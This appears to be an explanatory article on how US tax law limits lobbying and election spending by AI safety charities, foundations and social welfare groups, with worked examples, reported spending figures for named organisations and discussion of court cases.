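If the charity with a $3 million budget spends $250,000 on lobbying, it is $50,000 under its total ceiling. But if $115,000 of that was grassroots lobbying, it is $40,000 over the grassroots ceiling and owes $10,000 in tax. If it spends a further $110,000 on direct lobbying, its total reaches $360,000. The larger excess is now the $60,000 over the total ceiling, so it owes $15,000 instead.

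The charity keeps its exemption in both cases. The IRS withdraws exemption only if a charity's lobbying spending over a four-year period exceeds 150 per cent of its combined ceilings for those years, or if its grassroots spending exceeds 150 per cent of the combined grassroots ceilings. If this charity's budget stayed the same, it would lose its exemption only by spending more than $1.8 million on lobbying over four years, or more than $450,000 on grassroots lobbying.

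An example in the Treasury's regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, shows how much leeway this gives. A small charity that has made the election exceeds its ceiling in three years out of four. Its lobbying comes to $420,000 against combined ceilings of $355,000, or 118 per cent, so its total lobbying does not put its exemption at risk. It would owe a tax of 25 per cent of each year's excess, or $16,250 in total. Under the default test, a charity could lose its exemption over a single year of excessive lobbying.

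### What counts as lobbying?

A Treasury regulation, eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, defines lobbying for charities that have made the election. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or a legislator's staff that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Communications with other officials also count if the officials may take part in shaping the legislation and the main purpose is to influence it. A letter urging New York's governor to sign the RAISE Act would have been direct lobbying.

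Grassroots lobbying is addressed to the public. It must also refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it, and it must encourage people to act. A communication does this if it:

- tells readers to contact a legislator or another official involved
- gives a legislator's address, telephone number or similar details
- supplies a petition, postcard or the like to send
- identifies legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed, as undecided, as the reader's own representatives or as members of the committee considering it.

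A charity can praise a bill to the public as much as it likes if it does not encourage people to act on it. In one of the regulation's examples, a newsletter recommends that the legislature enact a pending tax bill but does not ask readers to do anything. This isn't lobbying, so its cost does not count against the ceiling. An AI charity could likewise tell 50,000 subscribers that Congress should pass a particular safety bill.

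Naming a bill's main sponsor to identify the bill is not a call to action. Writing "Alex Bores's RAISE Act" in June 2026 would have been fine under the lobbying rules but risky under the campaign ban.

"Specific legislation" includes a definite proposal that nobody has introduced yet. A charity that urges Ohioans to ask their legislators for a law modeled on the RAISE Act is lobbying even if no such bill exists in Ohio. But a vague appeal is not lobbying. The regulation's example is a pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send to their legislators, reading "I support a drug-free America". It does not count because the phrase does not refer to specific legislation. "Tell your senators that you want safe AI" would be much the same.

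A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins negotiating its position with the other parties. Until then, a charity can argue for an international treaty on AI without lobbying.

A special rule covers paid adverts in the mass media during the two weeks before a legislature or a full committee votes on a highly publicised bill. If such an advert takes a view on the bill's general subject, and either mentions the bill or asks the public to contact legislators about the subject, the IRS presumes that it is grassroots lobbying. The charity can rebut this by showing that it regularly runs such adverts or that the timing was unrelated to the vote. The regulation lists television, radio, billboards, and newspapers and magazines of general circulation as mass media. It does not list online adverts, so the ordinary definition of grassroots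 lobbying apparently applies to them, even just before a vote.

### Exceptions

A charity may publish an analysis of a bill and conclude that legislators should pass it, provided that it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The regulation calls this "nonpartisan analysis, study or research", even though it takes a side. In one example, a study finds a pesticide extremely harmful, supports a pending ban and names undecided senators on the committee. It qualifies because it covers the pesticide's possible advantages and does not tell readers to contact anyone. It would become grassroots lobbying if it added "You should write to the undecided committee members", or if it named the undecided senators but left out the evidence on the other side.

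The charity must also make the analysis available to more than one side of the debate, and using the analysis later can make it count as lobbying. Suppose the charity spends $40,000 on a report about a bill and shows it to a few dozen people. Two months later it emails the report to 10,000 people and asks them to write to their senators. The IRS would probably count the whole $40,000 as grassroots lobbying, which is more than half of what a charity with a $3 million budget may spend on it in a year. If the charity first sends the report to universities and newspapers, as widely as is normal for such work, only the cost of the later appeal counts. In either case, money paid more than six months before the first call to action does not count.

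Technical advice to a legislative body is exempt when the body or one of its committees has asked for it in writing. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the request to come in the name of the committee, not of one member, so an email from a legislator's aide is not enough. The reply must be available to the whole committee. Opinions on the bill qualify if the committee requested them or if they relate directly to the material it requested. An AI charity that expects to testify would do well to ask the chair for a formal letter first.

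The self-defence exception lets a charity lobby legislators about its own existence, powers, duties, tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to it. An AI charity could oppose a bill to remove its exemption, and could probably argue about the future of the campaign ban, without using any of its lobbying allowance. The exception does not cover bills that merely affect the charity's work or income. It also covers only direct lobbying, so asking supporters to write to Congress in the charity's defence counts as grassroots lobbying.

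Finally, a charity may discuss broad problems that legislators are also considering (the regulation's example is pollution), if it does not discuss the merits of specific proposals or urge people to contact officials about them. Most public writing about the dangers of AI easily meets these conditions.

### How the rules apply to AI safety work

| Activity | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A technical report that fairly sets out a frontier-AI bill's costs and benefits and concludes that it should pass | Not lobbying | Nonpartisan analysis |
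| A one-sided fact sheet for the same bill, handed to legislators | Direct lobbying | It takes a view on the bill without a fair account of the facts |
| Testimony for a state frontier-AI bill, on the charity's own initiative | Direct lobbying | It gives legislators a view on a specific bill |
| Testimony that the committee requested in writing | Not lobbying | Technical advice |
| A "call your senator" page against a bill to override state AI laws | Grassroots lobbying | It names a bill, opposes it and asks for action |
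| Comments to an agency on a proposed AI rule | Not lobbying | An agency is not a legislative body |
| An open letter asking AI companies to pause development | Not lobbying | It does not try to influence legislation |

Press coverage of a charity's testimony does not turn the testimony into grassroots lobbying, even if newspapers report the charity's opposition to the bill in detail. An open letter to companies becomes direct lobbying if the charity also sends it to members of Congress with a paragraph backing a particular bill.

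The freedom to deal with agencies matters because AI laws often leave the details to them. In the regulation's example, a group sends an agency a full set of proposed rules one week after a licensing law passes, and this does not count as lobbying. A charity could use up its lobbying ceiling helping to pass a frontier-AI law, then work without limit on how the state carries it out. Urging the president not to sign an executive order on AI would not count as lobbying either, but a page asking readers to write to the president in support of a bill is grassroots lobbying.

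The "call your senator" page is the activity most likely to reach a spending limit. Creating it may take only a few days of staff time, but $75,000 does not buy much national television advertising. Charities that want to do this on a large scale usually move the work to an affiliated social welfare group.

### Ballot measures

Under the regulation, voters count as legislators when they decide on a law themselves. A charity that tells them its view of the measure is therefore lobbying directly, whether or not the message contains a call to action. One of the regulation's examples of direct lobbying is a bumper sticker that reads "Vote NO on Prop. X."

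This helps charities because the limit on direct lobbying is higher. The charity with a $3 million budget could spend $300,000 on a local vote about a data centre, but only $75,000 on asking the public to write to Congress about the same subject. Spending can count towards the limit well before polling day, because a measure that needs signatures becomes specific legislation when the petition first circulates.

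Backing a ballot measure is not campaign intervention, because a proposed law is not a candidate. Alliance for Justice's *501(c)(3) Public Charities and Ballot Measures* adds that charities must still avoid suggesting support for or opposition to any candidate. That can be difficult if a candidate for mayor has made the data centre the main issue of the race. State campaign-finance law may require the charity to register or report its spending, even where federal tax law permits that spending.

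A dispute over a single data centre can involve several of these categories. Urging voters to approve a ban and asking the city council to pass one are both direct lobbying. Asking a zoning board to refuse a permit is not lobbying, because the regulation classes zoning boards as administrative bodies even when voters elect them.

### What AI safety charities report

Charities that lobby report it to the IRS each year on Schedule C of Form 990, which is public. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 return, which Siviq republishes, shows that it spent $401,201 on lobbying, all of it direct, against a limit of $1 million. That was up from $89,004 in 2021. Over those four years, the Institute spent $1,161,640 on lobbying, about 30 per cent of the $3,919,175 it was allowed.

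The Institute also spent $1.86 million on advertising in 2024 and reported no grassroots lobbying. Both can be true under the definition, because an advert about the dangers of AI counts as lobbying only if it takes a view on specific legislation and encourages people to act, or if it falls within the two-week rule. Schedule C therefore understates how much a charity spends on shaping opinion about AI policy.

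Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* puts the total in the Institute's federal lobbying disclosures, filed through the law firm Dentons, at about $450,000 up to March 2026, not much more than the Institute reported to the IRS for 2024 alone. The two figures are hard to compare because a lobbying firm discloses its income from federal lobbying, while Schedule C also covers lobbying of state legislatures and the charity's own staff time. The Institute's return also lists some lobbying in Europe.

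Two other well-known charities are smaller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches the dangers of AI more capable than humans and ways to govern it, had expenses of $6,508,701 in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Under the election, its lobbying ceiling would be about $475,000. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* reports a budget of $7.2 million for the Center for AI Safety in the same year, which would give it a ceiling of about $510,000.

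The Center also has a social welfare arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. It paid outside lobbyists $501,237 out of total expenses of $2.39 million, according to the return that Siviq republishes. A charity with the same total expenses would have had a lobbying limit of about $270,000. The lobbyists' fees alone, excluding staff time, were 186 per cent of that limit. A charity that spent at that rate for four years would have lost its exemption.

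Some state lobbying costs less. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, together spent nearly $50,000, not counting staff time, between January and mid-March 2026 on lobbying in Nebraska for a law requiring chatbot companies to publish safety plans. The newspaper called this a considerable sum for state-level lobbying, but under the formula a charity with a $250,000 budget could spend that much in a year.

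### How many charities lobby at all?

Most charities do not lobby. In a national survey published in 2023 by Independent Sector, a coalition of nonprofits and foundations, fewer than a third of nonprofits said they had done any advocacy or lobbying in the previous five years. A comparable survey in 2000 found a far higher share. Only a small minority of eligible charities have made the 501(h) election, although it costs nothing.

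Many charities have no reason to lobby, so these figures don't prove that the law is holding them back. Some probably don't lobby because they wrongly believe the law forbids it. The Future of Life Institute evidently knows the rules, employs lobbyists and has policy staff in the United States and Europe. It could still have spent another $2.76 million on lobbying between 2021 and 2024 without paying tax on it.

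## Which funders may pay for what?

A charity that is under its lobbying ceiling still needs money it is free to spend on lobbying. The tax code restricts some funders more tightly than the charities they support, and a grant agreement can add restrictions. For example, a private foundation may not pay for lobbying, but it may give to a charity that lobbies if it sets up the grant correctly.

### The tax on private foundations

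Section 4945 of the tax code taxes private foundations on their "taxable expenditures". According to PolicyRisk's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, these include lobbying, attempts to influence a specific election, most voter registration drives, unsupervised grants to groups that are not public charities, and spending for any non-charitable purpose.

Suppose a foundation gives a charity $200,000 on the understanding that the charity will spend it on adverts asking the public to back an AI bill. The foundation owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, or $40,000. A manager who agreed to the grant knowing it was a taxable expenditure owes 5 per cent, or $10,000, which is also the legal maximum. If the foundation doesn't correct the mistake in time, it owes another $200,000. A manager who refuses to agree to the correction owes up to $20,000 more.

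For foundations, the definition of lobbying is largely the same as for charities that have made the 501(h) election, with similar exceptions, including the one for nonpartisan analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets a foundation talk to officials about a programme that it funds, or might fund, jointly with the government, which could include a research programme on AI safety.

The IRS sometimes collects these taxes. It taxed the Parks Foundation and its manager over radio messages about ballot measures in Oregon. They argued, among other objections, that the tax violated the First Amendment, but the Tax Court ruled against them. Tax Notes reproduces the opinion in *Foundation Taxed for Funding Political Radio Spots*. *Ninth Circuit Affirms Parks Case* reports that they also lost on appeal.

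### General-support grants

The simplest way for a foundation to support a charity that lobbies is to give it money for its work as a whole. The charity may spend such a grant on lobbying, and the foundation owes no tax as long as it did not earmark the grant for that purpose. An IRS letter defines earmarking as an oral or written agreement that the grant will be used for lobbying.

A foundation can owe no tax on a general-support grant even if it knows that the charity lobbies. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity tells a foundation that it tries to change the state's mental health laws, then spends the grant on doing so, and the foundation owes no tax. In another, a foundation learns that a charity has exceeded its lobbying ceiling in past years but gives it a grant. The charity then lobbies so heavily that it loses its exemption. The foundation still owes no tax, because it did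 not earmark the grant or control the charity's lobbying, and the charity's earlier excesses had never been large enough to threaten its exemption.

This protection applies whether or not the charity has made the 501(h) election. But the foundation loses it if the foundation knows that the IRS is about to remove the charity from its list, or if the IRS has publicly announced the change.

### Project grants

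A foundation that wants to support one project must look at the project's budget. It may give up to the amount that the charity has budgeted for work other than lobbying. Suppose an AI safety charity plans a $400,000 project on a state bill about frontier models, with $280,000 for research and public education and $120,000 for lobbying:

| Grants for the year | Taxable amount | Foundation's tax at 20% |
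|---|---|---|
| One foundation gives $280,000 | None | None |
| One foundation gives $330,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| One foundation makes two grants of $200,000 | $120,000 | $24,000 |
| Two foundations give $200,000 each | None | None |

The last two rows differ because the rule applies to the total that one foundation grants to a project in a year, not to the combined total from different foundations. Alliance for Justice's *Grants & Lobbying* (2024) confirms that two foundations can together cover a project's whole cost, including lobbying. The charity may tell both of them afterwards that it lobbied with their money.

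The rule makes more sense as a limit on who decides whether a charity lobbies than as a loophole, even though foundations that may not pay for lobbying have paid for $120,000 of it. Neither foundation could require the charity to lobby, and each gave less than the cost of the research. In the regulation's contrasting example, a foundation gives $150,000 to a project but directs the charity to spend $20,000 of it on hiring a particular person to lobby. That $20,000 is taxable, although the whole grant is well below the project's non-lobbying costs.

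The foundation may rely on the charity's budget, or on a signed statement from one of its officers, unless it has reason to doubt the figures. For a multi-year grant, it can compare each year's budget with either the amount it pays that year or an equal share of the total grant, but it must use the same method throughout. The choice can matter when the charity plans most of a project's lobbying for the end, for example because the legislature will not vote until the third year.

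Many foundations are stricter than the law requires. Alliance for Justice's *Philanthropy Advocates Investing in Change in Texas* (2022) criticizes their standard grant letters for forbidding any attempt to influence legislation, a ban required only in grants to groups that are not public charities. A charity that signs such a letter has to obey it, even though the foundation could have left the clause out without risk.

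### Grants to social welfare groups

A private foundation may give money to a 501(c)(4) social welfare group, but only for work that a charity could do, and not for lobbying or voter registration. For example, it could pay the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for a study of AI accidents, but not for the outside lobbyists who worked on SB 1047.

The foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility", which IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* divides into three duties. Before making the grant, the foundation looks into the group's history, managers and practices. It then gets a signed agreement in which the group promises not to spend the money on lobbying, elections or voter registration, to repay anything it spends outside the grant's purposes, to keep records and to report every year. Finally, the foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its own annual return. The group must also keep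 the money in a separate fund, according to IRS's *Grants to noncharitable organizations*.

If the foundation fails in any of these duties, the grant becomes taxable, even if the group spent every dollar properly. When one foundation left a grant off its return and added it in an amended return after the deadline, the IRS treated the grant as a taxable expenditure. If the foundation fulfills its duties but the group misuses the money, the foundation can avoid the tax by taking reasonable steps to recover the money and withholding further payments. According to ArentFox Schiff's *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Guidance Plan*, the Treasury's 2025–26 work plan included a revision of these rules.

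Foundation money can still help the group's lobbying indirectly. If the Action Fund was going to pay for the study anyway, the grant leaves it with more of its own money to spend on lobbyists. The law allows this, but a group that does little besides lobby and campaign has little other work for a foundation to fund.

### Voter registration

The law treats voter registration more strictly than other non-partisan election work, such as publishing a guide to how the voting system works. A private foundation may earmark money for a registration drive only if the recipient meets the conditions in the IRS's *Influencing elections and carrying on voter registration drives*. The recipient must be a non-partisan charity that works in at least five states and over more than one election period. It must spend at least 85 per cent of its income directly on its own work. Excluding investment income, at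 least 85 per cent of its support must come from the public, governments or other exempt organisations, with no more than a quarter from any one exempt organisation. No more than half of its support may come from investment income.

The foundation also may not restrict the gift to one state or one election. An AI safety foundation therefore cannot pay for a drive to register young voters in Manhattan before a particular primary, even if the organizers mention no candidate and help everyone who comes. It can give general support to a public charity that runs registration drives, as long as it does not earmark the money for the drives.

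### Public charities and donor-advised funds

Unlike a private foundation, a public charity may earmark a grant for lobbying, but the grant then counts against the charity's own lobbying limit. Alliance for Justice warns that the same money also counts against the recipient's limit when the recipient spends it. Its guide *Public Foundations Can Lobby* explains that a grantmaking charity that has made the 501(h) election can avoid this double counting by following the private foundations' rules on general-support and project grants. Grants that follow those rules don't count as the grantmaker's lobbying.

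A charity may also give to social welfare groups. In 2020 the New Venture Fund, a charity, sent $86 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a left-leaning advocacy group, and $44 million to America Votes, which mobilises progressive voters. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$1 Billion in Gifts Attracts New Attention to the Rules on Charities* points out that donors to the New Venture Fund got a tax deduction they would not have received for giving to either group directly. The charity still had to make sure that nobody spent its money supporting candidates. Critics object that the grants freed up the recipients' other money to support candidates.

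A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor gets a tax deduction when they put money or shares into the account, and recommends grants later. The sponsor legally owns the money and decides which grants to make. It can give general support to a public charity that lobbies. But section 4966 of the tax code taxes sponsors on grants from these accounts to individuals. It also taxes them on grants to most other non-charities, unless the money is for charitable purposes and the sponsor supervises how it is spent.

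The Treasury proposed detailed rules on section 4966 in the Federal Register (2023). United Philanthropy Forum (2024), a network of funders' associations, asked the Treasury to clarify that sponsors would not owe the tax on payments used for lobbying. In May 2026, the Council on Foundations (2026) was still urging the Treasury to finish the rules. Until it does, a sponsor that pays for a social welfare group's lobbying takes a legal risk, so cautious sponsors will refuse.

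Donor-advised funds nevertheless give a good deal of money to charities with political interests. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, found that these funds supported politically engaged charities at about 1.7 times the rate of other sources of money. They counted a charity as politically engaged if it lobbied or had ties to organisations involved in politics. The finding does not show that the grants paid for lobbying. Donor-advised funds may attract rich donors who care about policy, or donors who use them to keep their names private.

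### How the main AI safety funders are set up

What an AI safety funder can support depends on which legal entity writes the cheque:

| Who pays | A charity that lobbies | A social welfare group's lobbying | Support for candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, if it does not earmark the money for lobbying | No | No |
| Public charity | Yes | Yes, within its own lobbying limit | No |
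| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Unsettled | No |
| Social welfare group | Yes, though not for its candidates' sake | Yes | Yes, if this is not its primary activity |
| Individual | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless election law bars the donor |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, uses all of the first four. Its *Our Structure* lists a public charity (Coefficient Giving Advisors), a social welfare group (the Coefficient Giving Action Fund), donor-advised funds, and the Good Ventures Foundation, the private foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Most of the staff work for two other organisations that do not make grants. One does research, and the other, a limited liability company, investigates possible grants and recommends them.

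The same team can therefore assess both a think tank and an advocacy group and direct each to a suitable funder. Good Ventures could give the think tank general support, while the Action Fund could pay for the advocacy group's lobbying. The law would also let the Action Fund do some election work, though the page does not describe any. If Coefficient Giving turns down a request for advocacy money, the reason is its priorities or the risk, since the Action Fund could lawfully pay.

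The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates applications and recommends grants to a few wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. The donors or their giving vehicles pay. If the payer is a donor-advised fund, an advocacy group faces the uncertainty about section 4966. Tallinn could personally pay for a social welfare group's lobbying, but election law bars foreign nationals from funding American election work.

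The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants to researchers and new projects, and Manifund is a website where donors and appointed grantmakers choose projects to support. Both pay through public charities, so they could lawfully fund some lobbying but not a candidate or a super PAC, even if a donor or grantmaker wanted them to. Because the grantmakers choose on the charity's behalf, a grant that one of them promised for lobbying would also count as earmarked.

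Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own pooled funds. The pooled funds are charitable money, so the usual limits apply. Clients can use money from any source to follow Longview's advice, including personal money given to a social welfare group. But Longview is a charity, so its staff would risk breaking the campaign ban if they told clients which candidates to support.

### What does a gift of $1 million cost the donor?

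An individual can pay for anything in the table, but the tax treatment varies widely. Since 2026, people who itemise their deductions can deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5 per cent of their income, and those in the top tax bracket, where the rate is 37 per cent, save no more than 35 cents per dollar deducted.

Suppose an employee of an AI company has an income of $5 million in 2026 and is well inside the top tax bracket. She gives $1 million in cash to a charity and makes no other gifts. She can't deduct the first $25,000. Deducting the remaining $975,000 saves her 35 per cent of that amount in tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. The same gift to a social welfare group or a super PAC would cost her the full $1 million, because she couldn't deduct any of it.

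Now suppose that she gives company shares worth $1 million, which she has held for more than a year and which cost her almost nothing. If she sold them, she would owe federal tax of 23.8 per cent on the gain (20 per cent capital gains tax and 3.8 per cent tax on investment income) and keep $762,000. That is what she gives up by parting with the shares, before any other tax effect:

- **Charity:** She owes no tax on the gain and deducts the market value, which again saves $341,250. The gift costs her $420,750.
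- **Social welfare group:** She owes no tax on the gain but gets no deduction. The gift costs her $762,000.
- **Super PAC:** She gets no deduction and owes tax on the gain as if she had sold the shares. The gift costs her $762,000 plus $238,000, or $1 million.

The third result comes from section 84 of the tax code, which treats someone who gives a political organisation property that has risen in value as having sold it at market value that day, according to PolicyRisk's *Transfer of Appreciated Property to Political Organizations*. Giving shares to a super PAC therefore has no tax advantage over selling them and giving the cash. It may be worse in practice, because the donor has to pay $238,000 in tax without having sold anything.

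The social welfare group may owe tax too. Its gain is measured from what the donor originally paid for the shares, so when it sells them it has a gain of almost $1 million. It normally pays no tax on this gain, but if it also spends money on elections that year, section 527(f) taxes it on its investment income or its election spending, whichever is smaller. At the current corporate rate of 21 per cent, a group that sold the shares and spent $1 million on elections in the same year would owe about $210,000.

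Colvin (2017), in *Donations of Appreciated Stock*, made this comparison at 2004 rates, when the donor would have paid 15 per cent and the group 35 per cent, so a donor who wanted to pay for immediate election work did better to sell the shares first. Since then, the donor's rate has risen and the group's has fallen. If the employee sells first, the group now gets $762,000. If she gives the shares, it keeps about $790,000 after tax, at the same cost to her. Colvin also suggested that the group sell the shares in one year and do its election work in the next, which still avoids the tax altogether.

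Gift tax does not change any of these figures. Gifts to political organisations have been exempt since the 1970s, according to an IRS ruling, and Congress exempted gifts to social welfare groups in 2015.

Staff at AI companies who give shares to a public charity can deduct no more than 30 per cent of their income each year, though they can carry the rest forward for up to five years. With an income of $1 million, this employee would need several years to use the whole deduction. If the company is not publicly traded, she also needs a professional valuation and probably the company's permission to transfer the shares. If she gives unlisted shares to a private foundation, she can usually deduct only what she paid for them, which in her case is almost nothing.

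The timing of a stock donation can also determine whether the donor owes tax. Journal of Accountancy's *Appreciated stock donation not treated as taxable redemption* describes a shareholder named Dickinson, who gave shares in a private company to a donor-advised fund at Fidelity's charitable arm, which then sold them back to the company. The IRS argued that he had in effect sold the shares himself and given away the cash. The Tax Court disagreed, because a donor has no income from property given away outright before its sale is fixed. An employee who waits to donate until a company buyback is nearly complete may owe tax on the sale.

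### Where grant-funded groups go wrong

Most mistakes that grant-funded groups make under these rules are in bookkeeping. Suppose a charity has a $300,000 grant for technical research, under an agreement that forbids lobbying. In March a legislature takes up an AI bill, and the researchers spend three weeks on briefings that urge legislators to pass it. The tax code allows the charity to lobby, but the grant agreement doesn't, so the charity may have to return part of the grant. Even if a project grant doesn't forbid lobbying, the charity can't move the money to another project in the same programme area, according to Alliance for Justice.

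This is hard to discover or repair without time records. If the charity did not record who worked on the bill and for how long, it can't show that it paid for those three weeks from other money or fill in its lobbying return accurately. An analyst who costs $150,000 a year and spends a tenth of her time on lobbying adds $15,000 to the charity's lobbying spending, before overheads. At a small charity, a few such people can make up most of the lobbying total.

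If a grantee decides to lobby more after receiving a project grant, the first payment does not become taxable, because the project-grant rule protects a foundation that relied on an honest budget. Later payments can be taxable once the foundation knows about the extra lobbying. In a regulation example, a charity budgets $100,000 a year for a project, half of it for lobbying, and a foundation agrees to pay $40,000 a year. The foundation then learns that the charity spent $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. If it still pays the second instalment and the charity spends the same amount on lobbying again, $30,000 of that instalment is taxable. A sensible foundation would stop paying, which would leave the charity short of money for the project.

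It is riskier still for a charity to lower the lobbying figure in its budget only because a foundation wants to give more. The foundation would then have good reason to doubt the new figure and could no longer rely on it for protection. The charity should settle its budget before applying and tell its funders if the plan really changes.

A charity with a sister social welfare group should report only its own work to funders. If it tells a foundation that "we" helped elect three senators, it has described an illegal use of charitable money, even if the sister group did the work and paid for it.

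A charity that depends on one funder may be unable to lobby at all. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) warns that a project that includes lobbying needs more than one source of money, because a single foundation cannot cover the lobbying part. If the only funder also forbids lobbying in its agreement, the charity cannot use the generous lobbying allowance that section 501(h) gives it. Relying on one funder can also threaten the charity's status as a public charity, which generally requires showing that at least a third of its support comes from the public. Large gifts from one person or private foundation mostly don't count towards that third. A charity that fails both this test and a more lenient one that the IRS applies to borderline cases becomes a private foundation and may no longer lobby.

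This problem is common in a field where a few donors supply most of the money. A modest amount of unrestricted money from other sources solves much of it. The charity with the $400,000 project could do all its planned lobbying with $120,000 from small donors, even if its foundation forbade lobbying with the other $280,000.

### Is non-deductible money more useful?

AI safety donors disagree about whether to give up the tax deduction. Those in favour argue that non-deductible money is scarcer. Charitable foundations and donor-advised funds hold much of the field's wealth, and that money can't be spent on elections, so individuals have to fund election spending. Curi describes one such donor, Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He gave to candidates of both parties who seemed open to taking the risks of AI seriously.

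Non-deductible money is also more flexible. A social welfare group can spend it on research, lobbying and some election work, and can shift it between them as a campaign develops. A charity can't shift its money from research to supporting or opposing candidates. This flexibility has some value for a donor who doesn't yet know whether a technical report or a Senate race will be the next useful thing to fund.

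The first argument against political giving is that it costs the donor more. For the employee giving shares, a dollar for a super PAC costs about 2.4 times as much as a dollar for a charity, and a dollar for a social welfare group costs about 1.8 times as much. With cash, both cost about 1.5 times as much. Scarcity alone does not justify the extra cost. A political dollar has to achieve proportionally more than a charitable one, and its results are hard to predict, as Alex Bores's defeat showed.

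Legal limits make money scarce for only some kinds of advocacy. A public charity can lobby with unrestricted deductible gifts, and the Future of Life Institute left most of its lobbying allowance unused between 2021 and 2024. A donor who gives such a charity non-deductible money for direct lobbying would give up a deduction unnecessarily. The shortage of advocacy money has probably eased now that groups such as Public First Action have raised large sums.

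The price argument is much weaker for the very richest donors. Someone who gives away most of their income every year soon exceeds the annual limits on deductions, and unused deductions expire after five years. Further gifts to charity then save no income tax, so giving $1 million of shares costs $762,000 whether the recipient is a charity or a social welfare group. An early employee or founder who plans to give away nearly everything can therefore fund advocacy at little or no extra cost, while a colleague who gives away a tenth of her income pays the full difference.

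The scarcity argument seems right for election work and large-scale grassroots lobbying, which charitable money can't pay for, but wrong for research and most direct lobbying. It also gives donors a reason to decide early, because an employee who puts her shares into a donor-advised fund gets a deduction but can never take the shares back to support a candidate.

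## How much election work may a social welfare group do?

Donors can fund election work through a social welfare group if they give up the tax deduction, but elections may not be the group's main activity. On the usual reading, the group may devote just under half of its activity to them. No statute or regulation gives that figure, and in 2024 a federal appeals court adopted a test that could make the safe amount far smaller. The uncertainty matters for Public First Action, the social welfare group at the centre of the pro-regulation network, because it sent about $24 million to super PACs in the first nine months of 2026.

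### Where the 50 per cent figure comes from

Although the statute uses the word "exclusively", the Treasury's regulation requires only that a group be "primarily engaged" in promoting the community's common good and welfare. Supporting or opposing candidates does not count as promoting social welfare, so it must remain a secondary part of the group's activity. Lobbying for AI safety laws and educating the public do count.

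Lawyers usually give "primarily" its ordinary meaning of "more than half". *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an article in the AI politics publication Transformer, gives the typical interpretation that political activity must stay below 50 per cent of the group's spending. But the regulation does not mention spending. If a group buys one $5 million advert for a candidate while hundreds of volunteers give talks about AI, its activity could be mainly political when measured by spending but mainly educational when measured by hours. The American Bar Association asked the IRS for a clear standard in 2004, but the IRS has never set one.

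IRS decisions on particular groups show only what is clearly too much election work. The agency's *Determination Letter 202022009* (2020) refused 501(c)(4) status to a group that had put most of its direct spending into communications for or against candidates. Other groups can't rely on such letters as precedent.

Cautious lawyers advise staying well below half, partly because the percentage depends on how spending is classified. An auditor may decide that an advert the group recorded as education was really about a candidate, and rent and salaries have to be divided between the two kinds of work. A group that aims for 49 per cent can therefore exceed half without spending more. In a complaint to the FEC, the watchdog organisation CREW (2026) calculated that Americans 4 Security gave between 49.17 and 50.31 per cent of its 2024 spending to federal election groups. Adding the group's own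 election adverts and a share of its overheads brought the figure to at least 50.55 per cent.

### The 2013 option and the freeze on new rules

The IRS came closest to naming a percentage in June 2013, after its delays in processing many applications from political groups, including Tea Party ones, had become a scandal. It offered quick approval to applicants who had waited more than 120 days if they certified that they devoted at least 60 per cent of both their spending and their time, including volunteers' hours, to social welfare, and less than 40 per cent of each to campaign intervention.

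Applicants who took the offer also had to accept a stricter definition, which counted any public communication that named a candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary, whatever its message. The IRS did not hold a refusal against a group, and the offer applied only to applicants in that backlog. The 40 per cent figure is still a useful sign of what the agency was once willing to approve without further review, and many lawyers treat it as a ceiling.

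In November 2013 the Treasury proposed a specific definition of political activity for social welfare groups and asked whether it should also limit that activity to a set percentage. More than 150,000 people and organisations commented. Groups on both left and right objected because the definition covered even non-partisan voter registration, and the Treasury withdrew the proposal in 2014. In December 2015 Congress added a clause to a spending bill that barred the IRS from using its funds for any new regulation or general guidance on what makes a group eligible under section 501(c)(4), and kept the standards of 1 January 2010 in force. Congress has repeated the clause in later spending bills. Its supporters feared that the IRS would write rules to silence the government's critics, but the clause also prevents the IRS from issuing general guidance on how much social welfare groups may safely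 spend on elections.

### *Memorial Hermann* and the stricter test

A court adopted a new standard while the IRS could not write one. The case involved Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization, a Texas nonprofit that coordinated medical care. About a tenth of its patients belonged to a Medicare savings programme, and about 81 per cent had health insurance from their employers. The IRS refused it 501(c)(4) status because its work mainly benefited insurers and health care providers, and the Tax Court agreed. The organisation appealed to the Fifth Circuit, arguing that the Tax Court should have considered only its primary purpose.

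Judge Haynes rejected that argument for a unanimous court in *Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024). She applied a test from a 1945 Supreme Court case about a Better Business Bureau, under which a group loses its exemption if it has even one substantial non-exempt purpose, however important its other purposes are. That test already governed charities, and Haynes saw little sense in reading "operated exclusively" differently for social welfare groups when Congress had used the same phrase for both in neighbouring paragraphs. She did not have to defer to the Treasury's "primarily", because the Supreme Court had ended deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024).

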